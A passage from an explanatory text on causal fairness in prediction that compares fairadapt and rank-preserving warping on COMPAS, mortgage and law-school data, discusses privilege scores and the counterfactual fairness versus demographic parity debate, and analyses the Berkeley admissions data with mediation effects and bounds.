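### The fairadapt method

Plečko and Meinshausen had already published a similar method, fairadapt, which starts from a different question: what would this defendant's record look like if he had been White? Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) describe the software for this method in *fairadapt*. The software goes through the graph in causal order and gives each person the value at the same rank in the baseline group. It estimates whole distributions instead of averages and residuals, using quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees.

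Critics of such questions doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping everything else about the person the same. Bothmann and colleagues say their own method has the advantage of intervening only on the mediators and the outcome. This is an advantage for anyone who shares the doubt, but it has little effect on the calculation, since both methods move people to the same rank in another group's distribution.

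Plečko and Meinshausen also use the COMPAS data, with a graph that includes juvenile offences. They print the records of five Non-White men aged 30 before and after the adjustment.

| Juvenile offences before | Juvenile offences after | Priors before | Priors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 | 3 |
| None | None | 8 | 5 |
| None | None | 17 | 13 |
| 2 felonies | None | 20 | 11 |
| 1 felony, 2 other offences | 2 other offences | 15 | 9 |

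The man with 20 priors ends up with fewer than the man with 17 because the method first removes his two juvenile felonies, and White men without juvenile felonies tend to have fewer priors later on. The method is "rank-preserving" only among people who match on the earlier variables, so the order of the whole group can change. A defendant who had 17 priors and no juvenile record might still ask why his record now looks worse than that of someone who had 20.

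Yes-or-no variables cause a different difficulty. If half of White defendants have misdemeanour charges but only 40% of Non-White defendants do, closing the gap requires changing the charge to a misdemeanour for one sixth of the Non-White defendants with felony charges (0.1/0.6). Nothing in the records distinguishes these people from the others, so fairadapt picks them at random. Two defendants with identical records can then get different predictions. The other method uses fractions, which avoids random selection as long as nobody rounds them.

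Fairadapt did well at making predictions equal across groups on the COMPAS data. Plečko and Meinshausen split the data at random 20 times and compared several methods on accuracy and on the gap between groups. Only reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight than others, did marginally better.

### Simulations with a right and a wrong graph

The true FiND world for Broward County is unknown, so Bothmann and colleagues used simulated credit data to test whether warping can find such a world. With simulated data, they could generate both the real world and the FiND world. Gender was the protected attribute and affected the amount of credit, savings and the risk category, with age as a confounder. Women made up 31% of applicants. Each of the 1,000 runs had 10,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing.

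In a second set of runs, gender also affected age, but the graph used for warping still had no arrow between them. The table gives the average gap between the predictions for men and women.

| | Right graph | One arrow missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before warping | 0.112 | 0.172 |
| After rank-preserving warping | −0.002 | 0.036 |
| After fairadapt | 0.001 | 0.056 |

With the correct graph, both methods closed the gap on average, but fairadapt's results varied about twice as much from run to run. 95% of them fell between −0.027 and 0.029, compared with −0.015 and 0.012 for rank-preserving warping. When the graph was missing the arrow, about a fifth of the gap remained after rank-preserving warping and about a third after fairadapt. The middle 95% of results lay entirely above zero for both methods, so a few unusual runs don't explain the remaining gap.

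The graph for the COMPAS data is probably missing an arrow too, because it assumes that ethnicity does not affect age. That is plausible for a county's population but not for the people its police arrest. If officers stop young Non-White men more often than young White men, Non-White defendants will be younger on average, and predictions that use age will include some of the effect of ethnicity. Plečko and Meinshausen found a similar problem in a well-known dataset on incomes, in which women were more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be Black. They attributed this to how the sample was drawn. They dealt with it by keeping only White people and matching men to women by age, but a court can hardly discard defendants in this way.

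The comparison favours rank-preserving warping (the residual method) more than it should, because Bothmann and colleagues fitted their warping models with the same types of distribution that had generated the data, while fairadapt ran with its default settings and had to estimate the distributions from scratch. *Privilege Scores* compared the same two methods in mortgage simulations and found them about equally accurate under the right graph. Under the wrong graph, the mean squared error was 0.024 for fairadapt and 0.017 for the residual method. The residual method therefore seems more accurate when the graph is missing an arrow, at least in small graphs like these, but otherwise the two methods perform about equally well.

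The two methods can still disagree about individuals. Bothmann and colleagues applied both to 1,000 real credit records from Germany and listed the four women whose predictions rose most under each. No woman appears on both lists, although all of them are under 40 and both methods changed savings more than the amount of credit. This disagreement matters if a court or a bank wants to use the method to tell a particular person how much discrimination has disadvantaged her.

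### The risk the public faces

The obvious objection to using warped predictions in court is that a judge's decisions have consequences in the real world. If the first model is right, about 83 of every 100 men like the 63-year-old will face new charges within two years. In that case, a judge who treats the figure as 30 will release many men who go on to commit crimes, harming people who had no part in whatever made the men's records longer.

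The reply that society may take responsibility for the effects of ethnicity is weaker here than in lending, because a government can compensate a bank for bad loans but cannot undo an assault. The victims may well come from the same neighbourhoods as the defendants, so part of the harm would fall on the group the policy is meant to help.

A better reply is to separate the court's decisions. Locking a defendant up takes away his liberty, and arguably he should not lose more of it because of the effects of his ethnicity. Decisions about how closely to supervise him after release, or whether to offer him treatment or help with housing, depend on what is likely to happen, so the court needs the real prediction for those. It could keep both figures on file and would not have to pretend that 0.30 is a forecast. The separation is imperfect, because close supervision also restricts liberty, and some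 defendants are so dangerous that no one would release them whatever the cause.

### Arrests as a record of offending

The objection also assumes that 0.83 is the risk the public faces, which may be wrong. The data record new charges, and people are charged only for offences that the police learn about. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that where police profile people by ethnicity, re-arrest is a biased record of reoffending. The number of priors has the same problem.

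How much this matters for warping depends on facts missing from the file. If 30% of Non-White defendants and 20% of White defendants face new charges, the reason could be that 40% of each group reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the Non-White reoffenders and only half of the White ones. The records would be the same if police caught three quarters of the reoffenders in both groups, and 40% of Non-White and about 27% of White defendants reoffended.

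In both stories, warping gives each group an average prediction of 20%. In the first story this is an improvement, because the groups are equally dangerous and the original model wrongly rated one higher than the other. Treating them alike adds no risk to the public, although 20% is still only half the true rate. In the second story, warping hides a real difference of 13 percentage points, and the objection about public safety applies in full. To find out which story is closer to the truth, a court needs other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims or records of police stops.

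If a court had data on policing, it could also remove just some of the effects of ethnicity instead of all of them. Plečko and Meinshausen consider a graph in which ethnicity affects how much policing a person experiences, and policing affects prior convictions. Earlier work had treated prior convictions as a variable that the court may use as it stands, but Plečko and Meinshausen suggest removing the part of the ethnic difference in convictions that runs through policing and keeping the rest. Many people who would reject full PA-neutrality in criminal justice could accept this, since it corrects an error in the record without excusing any offence. However, a postcode gives only a rough idea of how often the police stop someone, so a correction based on it would leave some of the effect of policing in the record.

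### Which group sets the standard

As with the lender's two standards, the choice of reference group sets the general level of the predictions. In the example above, the average prediction for everyone would be 20% with a White baseline and 30% with a Non-White one. Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

The order of the individuals changes much less. When Bothmann and colleagues reversed the direction in their credit simulations and warped men to the level of women, the ranks from the two directions had a correlation of 0.96, and the gap between the sexes still shrank to 0.007. The choice of direction therefore hardly matters to a court that gives 100 places in a treatment programme to the people with the highest predictions, but it matters a great deal if the court detains everyone with a prediction above 0.5.

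Bothmann and colleagues recommend warping the smaller group towards the larger one, because the larger group gives more reliable estimates. Most defendants in ProPublica's file are Non-White, so following this advice would make them the reference group and raise the predictions for White defendants. Some White defendants would then lose their liberty because of a risk that neither they nor people like them pose. That is a much worse mistake than a noisy estimate, so it seems better to keep White defendants as the reference group here, provided that the court accepts the loss in public safety.

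As a compromise, Plečko and Meinshausen propose warping the data in both directions, predicting each person's outcome in both worlds and averaging the two predictions. In the example this gives 25%. It also spreads the random draws over both groups, whereas ordinary fairadapt applies them only to the non-baseline group. But White defendants would still get predictions above their recorded risk, by 5 percentage points on average instead of 10.

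### Checking the result

As with the lender's FiND figures, no one can check the 0.30 by waiting two years to see what happens. The final model's accuracy does not show whether the figure is right either, because the outcomes that model predicts have also been warped. On the German credit data, accuracy for women rose from 71% to 75% after rank-preserving warping, but Bothmann and colleagues warn against reading such a change as an improvement, because the two models describe different worlds.

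Anyone can compare the average predictions of the two groups after warping. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that, if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute and no variable is excused, their adjustment makes predictions independent of the attribute even if the assumption about ranks is false. If it is false, though, the claim about individuals fails. They concede that nobody can test, even in principle, whether a person would have kept his rank in another group. They defend the assumption by arguing that a world in which very successful people lost their high rank would be hard to call fair. This is a reasonable argument about what the FiND world should be like, since people define that world by their norms, but it does not support a statement such as "he would have had 15 priors".

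In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues measure uncertainty from the sample by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data and reporting a range for each person's difference between the two worlds. In their simulations, ranges meant to contain the true difference 90% of the time contained it about 97% of the time, and about 94% when the graph had a wrong arrow. The ranges are wider than necessary, which probably helped them to still contain the true difference often enough despite the wrong arrow. They cannot be relied on to do so when the graph has a larger mistake, since every repetition uses the same graph.

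A court could at least repeat the calculation with several graphs that experts consider plausible, for example with and without an arrow from ethnicity to age at arrest. If the 63-year-old's risk stayed near 0.30 in all of them, the judge would have some reason to take the figure seriously. If it ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, the judge should see the whole range before deciding whether to release him.

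## Mortgage applications and the cost in accuracy

Leininger and colleagues argue that a bank need not lose accuracy when it replaces real predictions with warped ones. They claim that full PA-neutrality removes two conflicts that much of the research on fair prediction treats as unavoidable. One is between fairness and accuracy, since forcing a model to treat groups alike usually makes its predictions worse. The other is between different measures of fairness, several of which cannot hold at the same time.

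### Why measures of fairness conflict

Suppose the invented lender marks as risky 60% of the applicants who will default and 10% of those who will repay in each group, so its error rates are equal across the groups. The table shows the result for 1,000 applicants from each group, given the real default rates of 21% and 12%.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 210 | 120 |
| Marked, and will default | 126 | 72 |
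| Marked, but will repay | 79 | 88 |
| Share of marked applicants who default | 61% | 45% |

The same mark is right 61% of the time in one group and 45% of the time in the other. If p is a group's default rate (its base rate), t the share of defaulters the lender marks and f the share of repayers it marks, then

share of marks that are right = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

If t and f are the same in both groups, the result can differ only because p differs. The lender could make its marks equally reliable by changing t or f for one group, but the error rates would then differ.

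This is the impossibility theorem, which Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2017. A model cannot have equal false positive rates (f), equal false negative rates (1 − t) and equally reliable positive predictions (predictive parity) in two groups unless the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. Each side in the COMPAS dispute had picked one of these measures, since the company's standard, calibration, is predictive parity for scores.

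The theorem's first exception applies to the FiND world. Both groups default at the same rate there, 12% by the standard of group 0, so the same t and f make 45% of marks right in each. Equal base rates allow all the measures to hold together but don't guarantee it, since a lender could still have better records on one group than on the other. The FiND world guarantees it because the attribute affects neither the outcome nor the features that the model uses, so a person's group carries no information about the prediction, the outcome or how the two relate.

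However, they hold for outcomes in the FiND world. In the real world, the groups still default at 21% and 12%, and the theorem still applies. The FiND predictions are badly calibrated against actual repayment records. For example, the group 1 residents who get a prediction of 0.133 default 25% of the time.

### The Wisconsin test

Leininger and colleagues tested their claim on 83,808 applications for housing loans in Wisconsin in 2022, reported under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They kept only Black and non-Hispanic White applicants. Black applicants made up 5.2% of the total. Lenders approved 48.6% of them and 67.9% of the White applicants. In the assumed causal graph, race affects the loan's amount and purpose, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approval itself. Age and gender are confounders.

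They then trained one model on the original data, one on data warped with fairadapt, and one on data warped with the residual method. They measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen approved application gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, a fairness score of 1 means no gap between the groups, and 0.81 means a gap of 0.19.

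| | Original data | Fairadapt | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All four gaps nearly vanish and the AUC hardly changes. But the AUC would change little even if the model became much worse at ranking pairs that include a non-White applicant. Based on the approval rates, about 88% of the pairs it compares consist of two White applicants, and warping does not change their data. If the AUC for the other pairs fell by 0.10, the overall AUC would drop by only about 0.01.

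A second test, which Leininger and colleagues call appFiND, checks whether warped data resemble the FiND world. They trained eleven models on the original data, each with a heavier penalty than the last for a gap between the groups' average predictions. As the gap narrowed, the AUC fell on original test data, which is the usual conflict between accuracy and equal average predictions, but rose on warped test data. In 25 simulated datasets with a known FiND world, the true FiND data produced the same reversal.

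The test can detect a gap that remains after warping, but it reveals little about individuals. Suppose someone relabelled randomly chosen refused Black applicants as approved until the two groups' approval rates matched. Models that bring the groups' predictions closer together would probably fit those labels better too, even though chance alone decided who benefited.

### Accuracy at predicting what?

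Warping with the residual method raised the approval rate of Black applicants from 48.6% to 67.9%. The data include about 4,360 Black applicants, so this changed a net total of about 840 refusals into approvals. The AUC of 0.713 measures how well a model predicts this edited record.

The example of the invented lender shows how much the choice of record matters. The table gives the AUC for two of the lender's policies, where a higher predicted risk counts as correct if the applicant defaults.

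| | Real defaults | Defaults in the FiND world |
|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 0.625 | 0.547 |
| Remove direct, proxy and mediated effects | 0.600 | 0.566 |

Each policy does better in the world it was designed for. The lender's losses depend on the left-hand column, so fairness and accuracy conflict. They would not conflict if the lender cared only about the right-hand column.

Leininger and colleagues reply that accuracy should not be judged against the real record, because that record contains the bias the method is supposed to remove. They build on Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), who argued that accuracy on biased test data is itself biased. This is a strong reply when the target is a bank's own decision, because a model that predicted every past refusal correctly would also reproduce every refusal that was due to an applicant's race.

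It is much weaker when the target is repayment, because a missed payment costs the lender money whatever caused it. The Wisconsin data cannot show how large that cost would be because, as Leininger and colleagues mention in a footnote, the target there is approval and the data do not show who repaid. If banks had refused 840 Black applicants who would have repaid as reliably as anyone else, approving them would have earned the banks money. If the applicants were riskier because of poverty caused by discrimination, approving them would have lost the banks money. The AUC could be 0.713 in either case. *First-See-Then-Design*, by Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, makes the more general point that predictive performance is only a proxy for what a decision-maker gains or loses.

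### Privilege scores

Even if the warped predictions are no use as forecasts, they can be used to measure how a protected attribute has affected a person's prediction. A privilege score, the real-world prediction minus the warped one, is negative when the attribute has lowered the prediction. Bothmann and colleagues imagine a law school applicant, Bell, who uses her score of −0.2 to argue for admission with a full scholarship. The college admits her because her score is below a threshold it has set, which makes this a case of PA-focus.

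The researchers trace the sources of a score with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the arrows from the attribute to each mediator. For Amina, the mortgage applicant with a score of −0.67, warping both her degree and her type of job raises the real-world model's prediction by 0.37. The degree's share of this increase can depend on which feature is warped first. For example, warping the degree first might add 0.20 and the job then 0.17, while warping the job first might add 0.07 and the degree then 0.30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.25 for the degree and 0.12 for the job. The remaining 0.30 comes from keeping her warped features and switching from the real-world model to the one trained on warped data.

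Bothmann and colleagues calculated these scores for mortgage applications from 2022 in Louisiana, Wisconsin and New York county, this time comparing White with non-White applicants. They then estimated how much higher a White applicant's score is than that of a non-White applicant with the same sex, age, loan purpose, loan amount and debt category. They call this difference the race effect. The table also shows the average score of non-White applicants, split using the residual method.

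| | Louisiana | Wisconsin | New York county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 0.240 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| Race effect | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average score of non-White applicants | −0.249 | −0.102 | −0.039 |
| Through loan amount | −0.033 | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Through debt | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Through loan purpose | −0.024 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Remainder | −0.183 | −0.122 | −0.057 |

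The race effects are almost the same as the raw gaps in approval rates. This is expected, because warping raises non-White applicants to the White approval rate, after allowing for age and sex. Anyone who wants only a statewide figure can subtract one approval rate from the other. The method is more useful for the split and for individual scores.

Bothmann and colleagues conclude that racial bias is twice as high in Louisiana as in Wisconsin and five times as high as in New York. This ranking is fragile, because Leininger and colleagues found a gap of 0.193 for Wisconsin in the same year, where Bothmann and colleagues found 0.103. Leininger and colleagues compared White applicants with Black applicants only. They also seem to have counted approvals differently, since their overall approval rate is 67%, compared with about 82% in the other study. The mix of people classed as "non-White" may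 also differ between states.

The split is very different in the law-school data. LSAT scores accounted for 0.111 of the 0.149 shortfall in Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam, and undergraduate grades accounted for 0.022, leaving a remainder of only about 0.015. Black students had an average LSAT score of 29.5, compared with 37.2 for the others.

### What a large remainder can show

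In Louisiana, the remainder makes up almost three quarters of the average score. If the graph is right, a bank there could therefore not attribute most of the gap to non-White applicants asking for different amounts or having debts above 36% of income, the threshold between the two debt categories. In Wisconsin and New York county, the remainder is larger than the average score because the purposes for which non-White applicants borrowed slightly favoured them.

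The remainder is not proof that the banks discriminated directly, because it may also reflect mediators missing from the data, as Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge. The models did not include credit history, income or the size of the deposit, all of which a bank would normally consider. They also used coarse categories, which put an applicant who owes 37% of her income in the same group as one who owes 60%. If non-White applicants tend to be further above the cutoff, the effect of their higher debt ends up in the remainder.

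Some of the remainder may be error. The residual method changed one New York applicant's loan amount from $15,000 to −$84,770, and her predicted chance of approval rose from 0.32 to 0.87. In Louisiana, six non-White women with identical data had each applied for $85,000 to buy a home, and their predictions rose from 0.18 to 1.00. Banks there approved only 71% of White applicants, so a prediction of certain approval is hard to believe. With fairadapt, the average score in Louisiana was nearly the same as under the residual method, at −0.243, but the scores varied much less. The lowest 5% of non-White applicants scored below −0.451, compared with −0.815 under the residual method. An applicant in Bell's position could therefore pass or miss a threshold depending on which method the college chose.

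The split is also more sensitive to a wrong graph than the total. In the mortgage simulations, a missing arrow did little harm to the residual method's 90% ranges for a person's whole score, but the ranges for one part of the remainder, the average shift between the two worlds, contained the true value only 31% of the time. A 2026 version of *Privilege Scores* by Bothmann and colleagues adds statements about statistical significance and a way to train models that keeps privilege scores small. Statistical significance can rule out chance as the source of a gap, but it can't show whether the gap comes from a loan officer's prejudice or from credit history missing from the data.

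The small remainder in the law-school data also needs careful interpretation. If Black students had less time or money to prepare for both the LSAT and the bar exam, their LSAT scores would reflect that disadvantage without causing it.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Warping requires a causal graph and considerable work, and its most reliable result so far has been equal average scores across groups. A bank could get the same result by adjusting each group's scores until the averages match. Whether the bank would lose anything by doing so depends on how counterfactual fairness, which FiND predictions satisfy, relates to demographic parity.

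Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity if both groups have the same mix of background factors. For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background factor, which the final prediction repeats. Changing someone's group in this model does not change the factor, so the prediction is counterfactually fair.

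Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on law-school data. One method converted each student's predicted result to a rank within their own group, and then to a common scale. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.919, compared with 0.881 for a model with no fairness constraint. A method from Kusner and colleagues that estimates a background factor had an error of 0.936, and it ranked Black men in a very different order from the unconstrained model. Rosenblatt and Witter think a fair method should keep the order within each group, as the conversion does.

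In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness with Kusner, rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest setting, but not when background factors such as age differ between the groups for reasons other than the protected attribute.

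His main objection is that a prediction can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Take an applicant whose score is one standard deviation above her group's average. The simple conversion gives her a 1, and it satisfies demographic parity if scores are normally distributed. Counterfactual fairness requires that she would also have got a 1 as a member of the other group. Whether she would depends on the correlation between people's scores in the two situations. This correlation cannot be estimated from data, because nobody is observed in both. If it is 1, she keeps her standing and the prediction is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, her expected score in the other group is half a standard deviation above that group's average, and her actual score could be well above or below that.

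Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter wrongly treat a mathematical construct as a real cause in their proof. They had been open about using a "trivial" causal model, and they prove that every predictor with demographic parity is counterfactually fair in some model. But a bank cannot choose how race affects its applicants' lives, so Silva's argument is stronger. His example also shows that rank-preserving warping, by assuming that people keep their rank, in effect sets the unknown correlation to 1.

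*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) later proved that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a stricter form of demographic parity, which must hold among people with the same value of the background factor, such as ability. Equally able men and women must have the same distribution of predictions. The proof assumes that ability is independent of the attribute and can be determined from the records. It also treats other influences on a student's work, such as a distracting neighbour, as chance events that could turn out differently in the imagined case, which settles Silva's unknown correlation by assumption.

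An example with artificial data illustrates why overall parity is not enough. In the data, the background factor raises the recorded score in one group and lowers it in the other. Matching the two groups' overall distributions pairs the most able people in one group with the least able in the other. This matching removed the entire gap between the groups but left a quarter of the counterfactual unfairness.

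The same study gives a better estimate of the loss of accuracy than the Wisconsin test, because it compares predictions with law students' actual first-year grades. Compared with an unconstrained model, enforcing overall parity raised the typical error by 5.2% and left about 9% of the counterfactual unfairness, while the new method raised the error by 5.4% and left less than 1%. Rosenblatt and Witter's figures imply a similar loss of about 4% for parity.

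These costs are modest, but they depend on how good the estimate of ability is. When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability with a neural network instead of an explicit causal model, their method raised the error by only 0.2% but left 77% of the original gap between predictions for Black and White students, probably because the estimate still contained much of the effect of race.

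## Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The large remainder in the Louisiana mortgage data could come from discrimination by banks or from something missing in the records. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s over a similar ambiguity in applications to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. It would have admitted about 277 more women if both sexes had got in at the overall rate.

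Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, could not trace the shortfall of 277 women to particular departments, even though admission depended mainly on each department's own faculty. Of the 85 departments they could compare, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

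### How the gap disappears

Bickel and colleagues explain the puzzle with two invented departments. Machismatics admits half of its applicants of each sex, and social warfare admits a third. If 400 men and 200 women apply to machismatics, and 150 men and 450 women apply to social warfare, the university admits 45% of the men and 38% of the women, although neither department treats the sexes differently. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a gap in the total vanishes or reverses within the subgroups.

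At Berkeley, women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to enter. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would have admitted at its own overall rate. The total was 1,433, but the departments admitted 1,493 women. A difference of 60 or more in either direction would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. In the previous four years, the differences had ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, which chance could easily explain.

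Adding up results across departments can hide discrimination if some departments favor men and others favor women. If machismatics had admitted 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare 200 women and no men, the total number of women admitted would have matched the expected number exactly. Looking at departments one at a time can also mislead. The result in the department that looked worst for women would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of 85 departments looks that bad is nearly 6%.

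### Direct and mediated effects in two departments

In the usual causal graph for this case, sex affects admission directly and through the choice of department, which is the mediator. If men are the baseline, the natural direct effect is the result of changing only how committees treat them, and the natural indirect effect is the result of changing only where they apply. With d standing for a department, the formulas are:

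natural direct effect = Σ over d of [P(admit | woman, d) − P(admit | man, d)] × P(d | man)

natural indirect effect = Σ over d of P(admit | man, d) × [P(d | woman) − P(d | man)]

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints the counts for Berkeley's six largest departments, labelled A to F. Departments A and F differ the most.

| | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
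|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 825 | 512 (62.1%) | 108 | 89 (82.4%) |
| Department F | 373 | 22 (5.9%) | 341 | 24 (7.0%) |
| Both | 1,198 | 534 (44.6%) | 449 | 113 (25.2%) |

Each department admitted a larger share of women than men, but the women's combined admission rate was 19.4 percentage points lower. Department A received applications from 68.9% of the men and 24.1% of the women. The natural direct effect is 0.689 × 0.2035 + 0.311 × 0.0114, or about 0.144. The natural indirect effect is 0.621 × (0.241 − 0.689) + 0.059 × (0.759 − 0.311), or about −0.252.

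These add up to −0.108 instead of −0.194, because the effects interact. The advantage of being a woman is large only in department A, where few women applied, so it raised women's admission rate less than it would have if they had chosen departments as men do. Pearl imagines the reverse experiment, in which women keep their choice of department but write "male" on the form. Their admission rate would have fallen from 25.2% to 19.4%, so by this measure the direct effect is only 0.058. Adding this to −0.252 gives the full gap of −0.194.

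The same calculation for all six departments makes the choice of baseline look even more important. The direct effect favours women by 7.1 percentage points if one weights the departments by men's applications, and by 0.1 points if one weights them by women's. Department A received 31% of the men's applications to the six departments and 6% of the women's. Both figures for the direct effect are arithmetically correct, so one could quote the larger to argue that Berkeley favoured women or the smaller to argue that it was even-handed.

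### What the formulas assume

The formulas turn admission rates into effects only under certain conditions. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) sets out several of them. Both sexes must apply to every department, since otherwise one sex has no admission rate to put into the formula. Bickel and colleagues had to leave out 16 departments that had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Leaving out a department with no women applicants is harmless if women happened not to be interested in the subject, but the analysis would also miss a department so hostile that no woman applied.

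The most troublesome condition is that department choice and admission have no unrecorded common cause. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women are considering graduate school, and that half of each sex are strong in mathematics, which the data don't record. All the men apply to engineering, but only the 100 strong women do, because their teachers have discouraged the others. The department admits 80% of the strong men and 40% of the other men, so it admits 60% of the men overall, and it admits 60% of the women. Because the rates are equal, the direct effect of sex appears to be zero, but every woman who applied had a chance 20 percentage points lower than an equally strong man.

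The comparison is misleading because both sex and mathematics influence who applies to engineering. A variable that two others influence is called a collider, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them. Sex and mathematics are unrelated among all 400 people, but among the applicants to engineering, all the women are strong in mathematics and only half the men are. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Department A's admission rate of 82% for women may reflect a preference for women, or it may mean that only very well-prepared women dared to apply.

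Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying to a given field were equally qualified, but conceded that this could not be true in every field, since women had had less preparation in mathematics. The statistician William Kruskal soon objected to Bickel that there could be a hidden cause, such as the applicant's state of residence. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), later work on fairness has often cited Berkeley without addressing this objection.

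Recording applicants' preparation in mathematics would fix the engineering example, because one could compare men and women with the same preparation. It would not be enough if sex also affects how much mathematics people learn. Mathematics would then lie on two paths from sex to admission, one through the choice of department and one directly to the committee's decision. Suppose people judge the first path fair and the second unfair. To remove only the unfair part, a university would have to combine the department a woman chose given her actual mathematics with the mathematics she would have had as a man, but no university has records of both.

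*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that natural effects rest on an assumption about how outcomes in two such incompatible situations relate, which not even an experiment could verify. The assumption fails when the attribute influences a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as it does here with mathematics. Amina's bank had the same problem when it wanted to excuse her type of job but not the degree that influenced it. If all the effects are linear, one can still separate the paths by multiplying the effects along each path and adding the products, but admission decisions with cut-offs are not linear.

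The graph also has to be right. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, studied the COMPAS risk score with a graph they derived partly from patterns in the data and partly from background knowledge. It contains no causal path from race to the score. Under this graph, the whole racial gap, about 25 percentage points in the share of defendants with a high score, therefore comes from hidden common causes. In Bothmann and colleagues' graph for reoffending, ethnicity is a cause and there are no hidden common causes. PA-neutrality removes the whole gap that age and gender leave unexplained under a graph like that, but a rule that removes only the effects of race would remove none of the gap under Rho and colleagues' graph.

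Rho and colleagues think such a gap can still be unfair. They argue that when an algorithm produces the outcome and nobody knows all the hidden causes, a correlation with race should count against the algorithm even if race is not the cause. That is reasonable for an audit, but accepting it means giving up the idea that fairness concerns only what the protected attribute has caused.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

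If there may be a hidden common cause, the data no longer give one figure for the direct effect, but they still rule some figures out. Bhadane and colleagues use the controlled direct effect, the difference that being a woman would make if everyone applied to the same department d. It cannot be lower than

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

or higher than

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man).

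We treat departments A and F as the whole university. Of the 449 women, 19.8% applied to A and got in, and 4.2% applied to A and were rejected. The rest applied to F, so we don't know whether A would have admitted them. If all the women had applied to A, it would therefore have admitted between 19.8% and 95.8% of them. For men, the range is 42.7% to 73.9%. The direct effect in A is the women's rate minus the men's, so it lies between 0.198 − 0.739 = −0.54 and 0.958 − 0.427 = 0.53. In F it lies between −0.65 and 0.28.

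If a department's range excluded zero, sex must have influenced admission there, whatever the hidden cause, provided that nothing hidden affects sex itself. Bhadane and colleagues tested this on the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities, weighted by how well they fit the data, and all six ranges included zero in every set. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from the available data. This is more cautious than the conclusion of Bickel and colleagues, who found no pattern of discrimination by the committees.

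However, the test had almost no chance of finding anything. Even if the six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the range would have excluded zero only if the share of men and the share of women applying to some department added up to more than 100%. The largest sum is 44%, in department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied, so even total exclusion of women would have passed the test. In theory, a hidden cause could have steered each applicant towards a department that would reject them if they were a woman, and towards a different one that would accept them if they were a man. This is implausible, but the bounds allow for it because they assume so little about the hidden cause. A few facts about applicants' qualifications would help more than a better test on the same counts.

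Further assumptions can narrow the ranges. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liang and Wu, 2025) calculates bounds for randomised experiments in which some people do not take the treatment assigned to them. It builds on earlier bounds for the direct effect that assume monotonicity, meaning that an effect never helps some people and harms others. It also shows that assigning the treatment at random does not remove the uncertainty about the direct effect, because the mediator may still differ between people for reasons that affect the outcome. So even if someone could assign sex at random, an unrecorded cause of both department choice and admission would leave the direct effect uncertain.

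Rho and colleagues get narrower ranges by sampling many possible models with hidden causes and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Their range for the effect of sex on the COMPAS score through the charge and prior offences still runs from −0.06 to 0.17, so they cannot tell whether being a man raises or lowers the score this way. The range also depends on how the method samples the hidden causes, and the data cannot show which way of sampling is right. A court that wants a guarantee would have to use the extremes of the sample instead of the middle 95%.

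### Removing only the unfair paths

The formulas were meant to show how much of the gap a fair procedure should remove. Under path-specific fairness, it should remove only the influence that runs along unfair paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) estimate that influence and fit a prediction model constrained to keep it close to zero. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct each person's data instead.

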